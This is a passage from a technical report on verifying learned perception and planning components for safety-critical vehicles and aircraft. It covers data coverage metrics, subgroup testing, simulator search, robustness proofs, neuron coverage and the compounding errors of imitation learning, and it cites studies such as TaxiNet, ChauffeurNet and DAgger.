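The training method and data do not fully determine how a model will behave. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. They did much the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first been trained on a much bigger image collection. They then ran stress tests, which use images chosen to differ from the training data in a particular way. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard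 deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings and positions | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The identically trained copies performed almost the same on ordinary images, but on pixelated images the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict how well it would do on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues call the training process *underspecified* because many different models fit the training data equally well, and nothing in the process selects the one that will also work elsewhere. They argue that if a mismatch between training data and operation were the whole explanation, identically trained models should show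 the same defects.

This weakens the claim that a gap in the data is *the* cause of a failure, but the gap is still a cause. Underspecification arises because the training data contains too little information to rule out the bad models. Without images of wheelchair users at dusk, whether the carmaker's detector finds such people therefore depends partly on chance. The carmaker could train ten detectors and keep the one that does best at dusk, but it would first have to know that dusk was the problem and then have dusk images to compare them on.

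Random variation also affects the usual test for a data fault, in which engineers add the missing images, retrain and compare. Suppose that copies of the detector vary at dusk as much as the ResNet-50 copies did on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The difference between one old and one new detector then has a standard deviation of

2.4 × √2 ≈ 3.4 points

so an apparent improvement of 5 points could easily be luck. With 20 training runs of each, as in DeepCrime, the figure falls to

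2.4 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.8 points

and 5 points would be convincing. Few teams can afford to train a full-size perception network 40 times, but a handful of runs is much better than one.

All these measurements date from 2021 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how accurate a current detector would be. The step from ResNet-50 to BiT gives some idea of the effect of larger models and more data. Accuracy on low-contrast images rose fivefold, but the variation between copies more than doubled, so better average performance on unfamiliar images does not guarantee that retraining will reproduce the same behaviour.

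### What the experimenter already knows

When researchers plant a fault in training data, they know where to look for its effects. Sagawa and colleagues tested waterbirds on land because they had made that combination rare. They also knew which combination of bird and background each training image showed, and they tuned their methods on a validation set with balanced backgrounds. They acknowledge that tuning would be harder in practice, where the validation data might be as skewed as the training data.

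Rough knowledge of which traits matter can be enough to improve accuracy in the worst-performing group. In a related experiment on photographs of celebrities, the rare group was blond men. The researchers withheld the gender label and gave the training method labels for lipstick, spectacles, smiling and two facial features, which made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the original groups was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent when the method had the gender label and 37.8 percent with ordinary training under the same restraints. To choose these labels, the researchers still had to suspect that a trait related to gender mattered.

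Planted faults are also simpler than real ones. DeepCrime makes one kind of change at a time, whereas *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) notes that a real fault can combine several. A carmaker might have too few images taken at dusk, none showing wheelchair users, and might have labelled them carelessly. The combined effect of these defects may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

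Three species labelled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset are landbirds, an unintended error that researchers pointed out in 2022. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes tests in which the mix of species within the rare group changed between training and testing. Most of the older methods lost accuracy in the worst group, although the four groups, which are combinations of bird and background, stayed the same. Group DRO unexpectedly did better on the changed mix than on the original dataset because of the labelling error. The standard check compares only the four groups, so it does not separate the three mislabelled species from the rest.

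## Verifying perception components before deployment

Unlike researchers who plant a fault, a carmaker about to release a detector does not know where the gaps in its training data are, or whether there are any. Its engineers can find a gap either by comparing the data with a description of the operating conditions or by running the detector on the missing situation and seeing it fail. Either method fails if the people who wrote the description or chose the tests forgot the same situation as the people who collected the data.

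### Coverage of combinations of conditions

Suppose the carmaker describes every pedestrian scene by five attributes with four values each. They are posture (standing, walking, on crutches, in a wheelchair), light (day, dusk, lit night, unlit night), weather, distance and clothing. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 full combinations. Many of them will be very rare, so engineers often settle for covering every pair of values. There are ten ways to choose two attributes out of five, and each has 4 × 4 pairs of values:

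10 × 16 = 160

One way to verify a perception component is to test it on every pair of scene conditions, such as "wheelchair" with "dusk". If each image is described by five attributes with four possible values each, there are 160 such pairs. The method comes from conventional software testing, where interactions among a small number of factors cause nearly all failures, according to Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. Every image contains ten pairs, so 16 well-chosen scenes are enough to cover all 160. But those scenes contain at most 160 of the 640 possible triples, so a wheelchair user at dusk in the rain may well be missing.

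The coverage of a dataset is the number of pairs it contains divided by the number of possible pairs. If the carmaker's training set lacks only wheelchair users at dusk, its coverage is 159/160, or 99.4 percent. Engineers need to read the list of missing pairs as well as the percentage, because a percentage this high can obscure the gap. A pair also counts as covered even if the dataset contains only one image of it.

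Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, adapted the measure to compare two datasets with each other instead of with everything possible. If S is the set of pairs in the training data and T the set of pairs in the deployment data, the measure is

(number of pairs in T but not in S) / (number of pairs in T)

It is 0 if the training data contains every pair that occurs in deployment, and 1 if it contains none of them.

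Their example was a network that decides whether a small satellite picture contains an aeroplane. One set of pictures came from Southern California and the other from Northern California, both with almost no descriptive tags. *ATTL* (Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up co-written by Lanus and Freeman, explains that the researchers calculated twelve attributes from the pixels, such as average redness and the variance of brightness, and divided each into three ranges. They counted only pairs of one attribute range and one answer, "plane" or "no plane", which gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 pairs.

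| | Southern California | Northern California |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pictures | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Pairs present, out of 72 | 60 | 67 |
| Pairs that the other set lacks | 1 | 8 |

A network trained on the southern pictures was 98 percent accurate on southern pictures and 92.19 percent accurate on northern ones. A network trained on the northern pictures lost no accuracy on southern ones, although the northern set is only half as large. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, say that engineers could have predicted this surprising result from the coverage measure. That is true, but this is only one pair of datasets, and anyone guessing which direction would be worse has an even chance of being right.

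Ahamed and colleagues also used the measure to repair the network. They added to the training set every northern picture that contained a combination missing from the south, and compared the result with adding the same number of northern pictures at random. The targeted choice did better every time for combinations of three to five attributes. With 150 added pictures it scored 94.22 percent, compared with 94.12 for the random choice, and with 879 it scored 97.08 compared with 96.15. But part of this advantage may come from an easier test, because the added pictures were removed from the test set. The targeted choice thus removed every picture with a missing combination from the test, while the random choice left most of them in.

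Cody and colleagues provide more evidence that missing combinations matter. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four attributes: which digit it showed, whether the digit contained a closed loop, how much ink it had, and a region number. To assign the region numbers, they used a second network to compress each image into a few numbers, then sorted the images into 25 regions based on those numbers. They then separated the rotated images whose pairs of attribute values had all appeared in training from those with at least one new pair.

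| Rotation | Images with a new pair, out of 10,000 | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15° | 161 | 81% | 96% |
| 30° | 375 | 51% | 76% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 18% | 49% |
| 90° | 3,152 | 9% | 21% |

Images with a pair missing from training were clearly harder. But once the rotation reached 45 degrees, the network also failed on most images whose pairs had all appeared in training. The share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from training stayed between 5 and 10 percent at every angle, while overall accuracy fell from 95 to 17 percent. Cody and colleagues report a coverage figure that rises steadily as accuracy falls, but it measures how many training pairs are missing from the test images, not what the training data lacks.

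The digit example also shows what happens when an attribute is missing from the list. Only rotation had changed, and none of the four attributes recorded it directly. Ink and loops hardly change when a digit turns, but the region number does. When Cody and colleagues left out the region number, they found no correlation between coverage and errors. The invented carmaker would have the same problem if it left posture off its list. Its training set could contain all 96 possible pairs from the four remaining attributes without including a wheelchair user at dusk.

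Engineers can test whether an attribute of the data affects a model's performance, but only if they have recorded that attribute. In a talk, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) described experiments that leave some values of one attribute out of the training data and then test the model on those values. For aircraft in satellite images, the type of landscape and the hour of day had significant effects on precision, the share of reported aircraft that were real, but the camera's angle from the vertical did not.

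Aviation regulators are likely to ask for this kind of analysis. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects to demand "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", according to its concept paper, quoted in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). With dozens of attributes, there are many combinations to cover, even if only pairs are considered. The 2026 paper therefore proposes grouping attributes, identifying which depend on each other, and excluding combinations or testing them more sparsely where this barely affects the safety assessment. This makes the task feasible, but the list of gaps will omit any combination that engineers wrongly exclude.

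*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) adds an order for checking the data, using simulated near-collisions between aircraft. Engineers first check whether the data has the right proportions and density across the operating conditions, then whether any combinations of conditions are missing. If they reversed the order, the data they added to correct the proportions would change the mix of combinations, and they would have to check for missing combinations again.

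### Tests by subgroup

Coverage describes only the data. To find out whether a detector works on a combination, engineers have to test it on examples and calculate a separate result for each subgroup.

Medical imaging has some of the clearest cases of good average performance hiding poor performance on a subgroup. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses "hidden stratification" for data that contains unrecognized subgroups which affect how well a model works. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different and affect patients differently. The researchers tried three ways of finding such subgroups.

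The most direct way to check performance on subgroups is to have an expert write a fuller list of them in advance and label the test images accordingly. A network for hip fractures detected 98.1 percent of 643 fractures. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by location and appearance. The network detected only 90.0 percent of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1 percent of the 81 in the neck of the thigh bone, so roughly 7 of the 12 fractures it missed were in the neck. This approach depends entirely on the expert's list. Labelling every possible subgroup may also be impossible in practice, and a new treatment can make the list obsolete by changing what appears in the images.

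An expert can also look for a pattern in the model's mistakes. Researchers did this with a network that had learned to recognize pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest, on chest X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the patients the network missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. To measure how well the network separated patients with a collapsed lung from other patients, the team used the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

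| Patients with a collapsed lung | Probability of the right order |
|---|---:|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

Drains were visible in 80 percent of the cases in the test set. The network had apparently learned to use the drain as a shortcut, much as the bird classifier used water. It was therefore worst at finding untreated patients, the ones in danger. In this report's terms, the data had a bias in proportions, because untreated patients were present but rare. If the test set had contained none, reviewing the errors would not have revealed this weakness. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add that reviewing errors works poorly for very rare subgroups, even when the model nearly always fails on them, because an auditor may see too few cases to notice a pattern.

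The third way is to let an algorithm propose the subgroups. The team used k-means clustering to divide the images into two to five groups, putting together images for which the network computed similar numbers just before its final scores. They then compared groups with high and low error rates. In the X-ray set, drains appeared in 17 percent of the high-error group and 84 percent of the low-error group, so a doctor looking at the two would probably have noticed the difference. The method failed on a collection of bone and joint X-rays, where images with metal implants made up 29 percent of one group and 26 percent of the other.

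Newer work has tried to improve such methods, so far mostly for medical images. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) presents CAPRA, which is meant to find subgroups that matter in use when the tags needed to define them are incomplete or absent. It would supply the group definitions that training methods such as group DRO need to protect the worst-off group. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why the older techniques miss failures. Sorting by recorded attributes cannot find a problem caused by an unrecorded property of the image. Methods that flag images far from the training data catch striking outliers but struggle with subtle changes in how a machine takes the picture. Clustering has a more basic weakness because it relies on the network's internal representations, and training encourages the network to discard variation that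 seems irrelevant to its task.

If the hypothetical detector never learned to represent wheelchairs, it might place some wheelchair users near bicycles and others near rubbish bins. They would then be scattered over several clusters, none of which has an alarming error rate.

Most published subgroup tests of pedestrian detectors use attributes that a person can see in the image. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pretrained detectors on four datasets of street images. Two people independently labelled pedestrians by gender and as adult or child, and largely agreed. This produced 16,070 gender labels and 20,115 age labels. One dataset already had 3,513 labels for skin tone. The researchers used only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely obscured by other objects, because labels for the others would have been guesswork.

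The detectors missed a larger share of children than of adults, by an average of 20.14 percent (apparently percentage points). The gap was 1.19 percent between men and women and 0.44 percent between people with darker and lighter skin, although the detectors missed more women than men at night. The small difference by skin tone is consistent with Wilson and colleagues' early finding, which disappeared on a larger sample.

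A gap this large for children deserves attention, but the test alone does not identify its cause. Children may be rare in the training data. They are also shorter, so they fill fewer pixels than adults at the same distance. The lower limit of 50 pixels does not make the two groups equally tall in the images. To identify the cause, engineers would need to compare results for children and adults of equal height in pixels, then add pictures of children to the training data and retrain. The eight detectors are also common research models, and their results may differ from those of the detectors in cars on sale.

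Li and colleagues had no category for wheelchair users, so a detector that missed all of them could have passed every comparison. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) comes closer to such a category by analysing pedestrian detection by pose and by how much of the person is hidden. Even with the right category, a team needs enough cases. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 percent of people in a category, the team must test it on 299 of them without a miss.

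### Searching in a simulator

A simulator can easily produce rare situations, and a search algorithm can look for the ones that cause failures. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead. A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering command.

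Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. For tests that began off the line, the researchers gave the aircraft 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there until the end of the 30-second run. They used the toolkit VerifAI, which samples test conditions, runs the simulator and records by how much each run met or broke the requirement. This margin is more useful than a pass or fail because a search can move towards conditions in which the margin shrinks.

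The Berkeley researchers received the network from Boeing without being told which images had trained it, so they did not know where its gaps might be. They varied six things:

- the starting position, up to 8 metres to either side of the centre line and up to 2,000 metres along the runway, which counts as two
- the starting angle, up to 30 degrees off
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- the type of cloud, from clear to stormy
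- the amount of rain

The aircraft met the requirement in only 55.2 percent of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1 percent. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates, every run succeeded, so the fault was in the network and not in the controller.

Plots of the margin against each condition revealed several problems. TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. Between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, it often steered off the runway, because another runway crosses there and interrupts the painted lines. It also did badly in the early afternoon under a clear sky, even though the picture was bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the image shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. They switched off shadows in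 the simulator, and the erratic behaviour disappeared.

TaxiNet's simulator produced shadows and crossings as consequences of the time, the weather and the airport's layout, although neither was on the list of conditions. This is an advantage over a coverage table, which can contain only what somebody put into it. However, the simulator could not have produced an object that nobody had modelled.

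The researchers then drew new training images at random from the same range of conditions, without changing the size of the training set or the training settings. In one of two variants, they used a sampling method that spreads conditions more evenly than chance does. In the other, they included more images from the start of the runway and around the crossing.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
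|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| New, random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New, evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New, extra images of the start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

With the random set, performance became steady throughout the day and under every type of cloud. Only the images had changed, so this is good evidence that the original data was at fault. The crossing remained difficult. Adding images of it to a dataset of fixed size meant including fewer of the rest of the runway. With the extra images, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still typically strayed by several metres there and did worse than before on the rest of the runway.

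Adding images did not reliably help either. Starting from the network with 82 percent success, the team enlarged its training set by a fifth and continued training. Success rose to 85 percent with more general images, but fell to 73 percent when all the new images showed the crossing. A third version used a search that had learned where failures were common. After about 1,200 runs, the search placed about 95 percent of its tests between 1,200 and 1,600 metres along the runway, having found the crossing by itself. Training on images from those tests left success at 82 percent. A search can thus be good at locating a gap and still be a poor guide to how much of the new data should cover it.

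Fremont and colleagues stress that a 14 percent failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a simple prototype. They completed only one round of search and retraining. The comparison also favored the improved networks, because their training images and tests came from the same simulator and range of conditions.

It is hard to tell how much of this would apply to a real runway. A simulator can cause failures that would never happen outdoors, because the network reacts to something artificial in the graphics. It can also hide real failures by leaving out glare, dirt on the lens or worn paint. In the TaxiNet study, for example, the simulator seemed to draw rain only at settings of about 25 percent or more, so a test at 20 percent would have been recorded as rainy although the network saw a dry runway. The researchers noticed this and adjusted the range.

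Engineers can check a simulator by repeating some of its tests physically, as *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) does for cars. They should include tests that the system passed in simulation, because repeating only the failed tests cannot reveal failures that the simulator misses.

### Proofs about a network

Testing examines one input at a time. A mathematical verifier can establish that a property holds for infinitely many inputs at once, which sounds like the answer to the limits of testing. The property that researchers most often try to prove is *local robustness*. For a known image x that a network f classifies correctly, and a small number ε, it is

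f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε

A verifier tries either to prove this or to find an image for which it is false. One way to prove it is to calculate the range of values that each artificial neuron can take. Suppose a small network has two input pixels, a and b, and reports a pedestrian if 3a − b is above 0.5. Both pixels are 0.5 in the known image, and ε = 0.1, so each can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The score is therefore at least 3 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.6. This proves, without testing any images, that the network reports a pedestrian for every permitted image.

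In a network with many layers, these ranges become too wide because the calculation ignores which values can occur together. The verifier then has to divide the problem into cases, whose number can grow exponentially. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, consider formal methods feasible only for networks of a few thousand neurons, whereas the networks in safety-critical functions usually have millions of neurons and parameters. The National Academies reached a similar judgement a year later. Researchers have nevertheless applied robustness analysis to aviation, as in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024).

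If ε is two steps on a brightness scale of 255, the proof covers near-copies of x, such as the same picture with slight sensor noise. Moving a person a few pixels to the side changes many pixels by more than that. A picture of a wheelchair user at dusk lies far outside the region around any image in the carmaker's collection. A faster verifier would settle more of these questions in the time allowed, but it would not help with gaps in the data, because each question would still concern the region around an existing image.

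Engineers also cannot raise ε until the regions include everything. Once ε reaches half the brightness scale, the region around every image contains the same uniformly grey picture. The network would then have to classify that picture as containing a pedestrian, because it lies in the region around a photograph of a pedestrian, and as containing no pedestrian, because it also lies in the region around a photograph of an empty road.

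The proof also assumes that x is labeled correctly. If annotators left wheelchair users unmarked and the network learned to ignore them, engineers could still prove that the network is robust on those inputs.

Engineers could come closer to checking the detector's behaviour in the gap by trying to prove one of Salay and Czarnecki's invariants, such as that the detector still finds the same person when the whole image becomes darker. But like a test of that invariant, the proof would need a daylight picture of a wheelchair user and a realistic imitation of dusk. To prove something about all wheelchair users at dusk, engineers would have to define in terms of pixels what such a person looks like. In *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, a doctoral thesis on pedestrian detection, Gauerhof gives the difficulty of writing a thorough specification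 as one reason formal proof remains hard for perception.

### Counting neurons

Neuron coverage borrows the idea of code coverage. Engineers run all the test images and count the neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold at least once:

neuron coverage = neurons activated at least once / all neurons

A finer version divides the range between each neuron's lowest and highest recorded outputs into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another looks at which neurons are active together. These measures are appealing because they count what happens inside the network, so nobody has to list any attributes.

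This is also the main reason the measure detects omissions poorly. Walkers at dusk activate whatever neurons respond to poor light, and wheelchair users at noon activate those that respond to wheels and seated figures. Tests with these two groups can therefore reach full coverage without including any wheelchair users at dusk. If the training data contained no wheelchair users at all, the network may have no neuron that responds to them, in which case leaving them out of the tests does not lower coverage.

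Counting combinations of neurons avoids the first problem but creates another, since many combinations may not correspond to any picture a camera could take. According to Cody and colleagues, critics have raised this objection to earlier coverage measures for deep learning. The critics argued that dividing outputs into sections creates a huge space with few natural images and many artificial ones made to fool the network, and that coverage is not correlated with errors on natural images. Cody and colleagues reply that their results on images of digits refute the second claim. But they measured coverage over image attributes, not neurons, so their result does little to support neuron coverage.

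Sahu and Carlan altered pictures of traffic signs until the pictures produced the neuron patterns that the test set had lacked. The network then missed 98.33 percent of the stop signs, compared with 3.33 percent in the original test. This may have exposed a serious weakness, or the altered pictures may no longer have looked like anything on a road. An engineer would have to look at them to decide.

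### Choosing tests by the defect they might reveal

Since each of these measures misses something, it makes sense to combine them. Sahu and Carlan, who worked at the safety company Edge Case Research, took the idea from conventional software, where a good test case is one that has a chance of revealing a particular kind of defect at reasonable cost. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of data quality and state which kind of defect it addresses. Coverage of pairs, for example, addresses conditions missing from the test set.
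2. Calculate the measure. If it falls short of its target, collect or generate new test data.
3. Run the component on the new data. If it performs worse than before, the data is worth keeping because it has exposed a weakness.
4. Repeat with another measure that addresses another kind of defect.

The third step keeps the test set small, but it means the engineers choose tests based on which images are hard for the current network. After retraining, different images may be hard, and the ones the engineers threw away could now be useful.

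Their first case was a component that recognizes stop signs, tested on a German collection with 43 types of traffic sign. No image had the label "snow", so they added artificial snow. The component then missed 32.6 percent of stop signs, up from 3.33 percent. They also added faint noise designed to make the component mistake other signs for stop signs, and it did so in 25.82 percent of cases.

The second case was a network that marks the pixels belonging to railway tracks and other parts of a scene, trained on 4,200 images taken from trains and trams. The researchers scored it by the overlap between its marking and the correct one, averaged over the kinds of object. To measure coverage, they counted pairs of labels such as "road", "fence", "human" and "rail track", and found that the dataset contained 712 of 714 possible pairs, or 99.71 percent. But the weather labels were sunny, rainy and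 cloudy, and did not include fog. When the researchers added artificial fog to the 1,000 test images, the score fell from 57.68 to 43.87 percent. Random noise, such as a bad sensor might produce, reduced it from 57.89 to 4.83 percent.

The railway case is a real example of almost perfect coverage despite an unlisted attribute value, in this case fog. The researchers thought of fog themselves, without any indication from the coverage measure.

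In both cases the lower scores show that the component does badly on the altered pictures, but not that a gap in the training data is responsible, because Sahu and Carlan did not retrain the component with snowy or foggy images and compare the results. They used artificial weather because collecting real pictures was too much work for the study, and they leave open whether the artificial pictures are acceptable as test data.

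Sahu and Carlan mention CV-HAZOP, a hazard analysis adapted to computer vision, as a way to help engineers think of conditions like fog. A team goes through every part of the system and combines each parameter with a short guide word. Combining "light source intensity" with "more", for instance, leads the team to consider overexposed objects. Combining it with "less" might have led the invented carmaker to consider dusk. The method would have brought up wheelchair users only if someone had already listed posture as a parameter.

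## Verifying planning components before deployment

A planning component influences its own future inputs much more than a pedestrian detector does, because its output moves the car. Many learned planners copy human drivers, a method known as imitation learning. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, each training example pairs a traffic situation with what an expert driver did in it. Expert drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of a car that is half a metre too far right and pointing at the kerb. A small steering error by the planner can put the car in such a situation.

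This omission is hard to find by listing road conditions, since the recordings may include the same street, weather and types of road user. It also depends on the planner, because two planners trained on the same recordings make different mistakes and so reach different situations that the recordings lack.

### How small mistakes add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Suppose a planner makes T decisions in a row. In situations taken from the expert's driving, it departs from the expert's choice with probability ε. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for a moment spent off the road. If J is the expected total cost, then

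J(planner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the planner's expected cost can exceed the expert's by up to 10. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the limit would be Tε, or 0.1.

The cost grows roughly with the square of the drive's length because a longer drive increases both the chance of a mistake and the number of steps after it. The probability of at least one mistake in 100 decisions is about 9.5 percent. In a bad case the car never recovers, so every step from the first mistake onwards adds 1 to the cost. That mistake comes about halfway through on average and leaves some 51 such steps, so the expected cost is 0.095 × 51, or roughly 4.9. Doubling the length of the drive nearly doubles both factors, so the cost grows almost fourfold.

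A planner that decides ten times a second makes 1,000 decisions (T) in a 100-second drive. If it agrees with the expert 99.9 percent of the time, its error rate (ε) is 0.001 and T²ε is 1,000, which is the number of mistakes it would make by going wrong at every step. The formula therefore guarantees nothing for a drive of that length.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

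1. Record the expert and train a first planner on the recordings.
2. Let that planner drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on everything, and repeat.

The dataset gradually fills with the situations that the planner itself brings about. The guarantee becomes

J(planner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′ + a constant

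Here ε′ is the lowest average loss that any planner of the chosen type could achieve on the situations collected over all rounds. u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and ε′ = 0.001, the middle term is 0.1 for 100 decisions. If recovering from a wrong decision adds as much to the total cost as five bad steps, u is 5 and the term is 0.5.

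This linear growth depends on several assumptions. The expert must be able to recover from the planner's mistakes within a few steps, because otherwise u grows with T and the error can again grow with the square of T. The number of training rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the simplest version of the proof assumes unlimited recordings in each round. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which a deep network's loss generally isn't. It guarantees only that one of the planners produced during training is good, so engineers still have to identify it by testing.

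Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a half-trained player can fail without hurting anyone. On a real road, someone would have to let a half-trained planner steer towards the kerb and then specify how a good driver would have corrected it.

### Adding recoveries to the data

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), at the robotaxi company Waymo, avoided that problem by adding artificial mistakes to the training data. In *ChauffeurNet*, they trained a planner on about 26 million examples, equal to some 60 days of continuous driving. Its input was a simplified view from above, with the road, the traffic lights and a box for every road user, which made recordings easy to alter. They moved the car by up to half a metre in each direction at the midpoint of a recorded path, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original.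 They gave these artificial examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the planner would not learn to swerve.

Some of the altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road, which was useful because the recordings contained no collisions. The researchers added terms to the loss that penalized overlapping another road user or leaving the road. In half of the examples, they switched off the reward for copying the driver so that these penalties counted for more.

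Simulation tests compared versions of the planner on 20 variations of each situation. All versions could follow a lane and stop for red lights. When the car started off-centre before a bend, the version trained only on real driving never recovered. The version trained with altered paths as well recovered in half of the cases, and the full method recovered in all of them. Since the first two versions differ only in their data, this is fairly direct evidence that the first one failed because its training data lacked examples of recovery. However, the test used the same kind of displacement as the training and had only 20 cases.

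The altered paths alone did not prevent collisions with a car parked on the edge of a narrow street. Every version except the full one hit the car about half the time. The full version hit it in 10 percent of cases, some of which may have been unavoidable at the starting speed. Behind a slow vehicle, the full version did worse than a simpler one. It twice tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road.

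The researchers then measured how far each planner's predicted path was from the human driver's on 10,000 recorded examples. Pure imitation came closer than the full method but drove clearly worse, so a carmaker that used recorded data to choose between the two would have picked the wrong one.

### When more data or more input makes driving worse

One might expect enough ordinary driving to fill the gaps eventually. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in the simulator CARLA, where an automated expert with full knowledge of the scene supplied 100 hours of examples. Their network received a camera image, the car's speed and a direction such as "turn left". They counted a run as successful if the car reached its goal in time without a collision. These are the success rates after training on 10 hours:

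| Traffic | Familiar town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

The network coped well with unfamiliar streets as long as they were empty. Other road users caused most of the failures.

Increasing the training data to 50 or 100 hours often made the results worse, particularly in dense traffic and new surroundings. The extra hours came from the same small town and consisted mostly of the same few behaviours, so they skewed the proportions of the data further. The network also reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were common in the training data.

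The car often stopped and did not start again. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next frame, because it is waiting at a light. The network therefore learned to associate zero speed with not accelerating. The share of runs that failed this way rose with the amount of training data. Codevilla and colleagues reduced but did not eliminate the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. They also found large differences between training runs. Of two networks that differed only in their random seed, one hit other vehicles more often and the other tended to stop for no reason.

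Causal confusion is mistaking a correlate for a cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Suppose the driver brakes for a pedestrian for three seconds and the camera takes ten pictures a second. If the light is off in the first picture and on in the other 29, a planner that brakes only when the light is on will match the driver in 29 of the 30 pictures. On the road it will never begin to brake, because the light stays off until the planner brakes. A planner that cannot see the dashboard drives better, despite having less information, because it has to use the pedestrian instead.

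The recordings do contain the one informative picture, so this is another bias in proportions. It becomes serious because the planner's own behaviour changes those proportions. If the planner never starts braking, the light is off in every picture of the approaching pedestrian.

Information about the car's recent movements can have the same effect as the dashboard light. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another team's results from a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's past path predicted held-out expert actions better than one that did not, but it averaged 6.5 collisions when driving, compared with 3.4 for the other network, although both counts varied widely. Bansal and colleagues had foreseen this problem and hid the past path in half of their training examples. They explain that a network may otherwise learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing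 down. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats copying the previous action as a widespread special case and tries to remove it using only recorded data.

If the light and the braking always occur together, more recordings of the same driver cannot show which input is the cause. Someone has to separate them, for example by switching the light on and checking whether the expert brakes. De Haan and colleagues train a single network that can work with any subset of its inputs. They then either let versions with different subsets drive, or ask an expert about the situations in which the versions disagree most. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, don't need to question the expert further, but they must be able to choose the starting state of each demonstration. They tested this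 on balancing a pole and moving a simple arm, which are much simpler tasks than driving in city traffic.

### A test set of mostly straight roads

Causal confusion is hard to detect with held-out recordings because the misleading cue is as reliable there as in the training data. A lack of variety in the recordings weakens the test further. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that 73.9 percent of nuScenes, a dataset that many researchers had used to rank planners, shows the car driving straight ahead.

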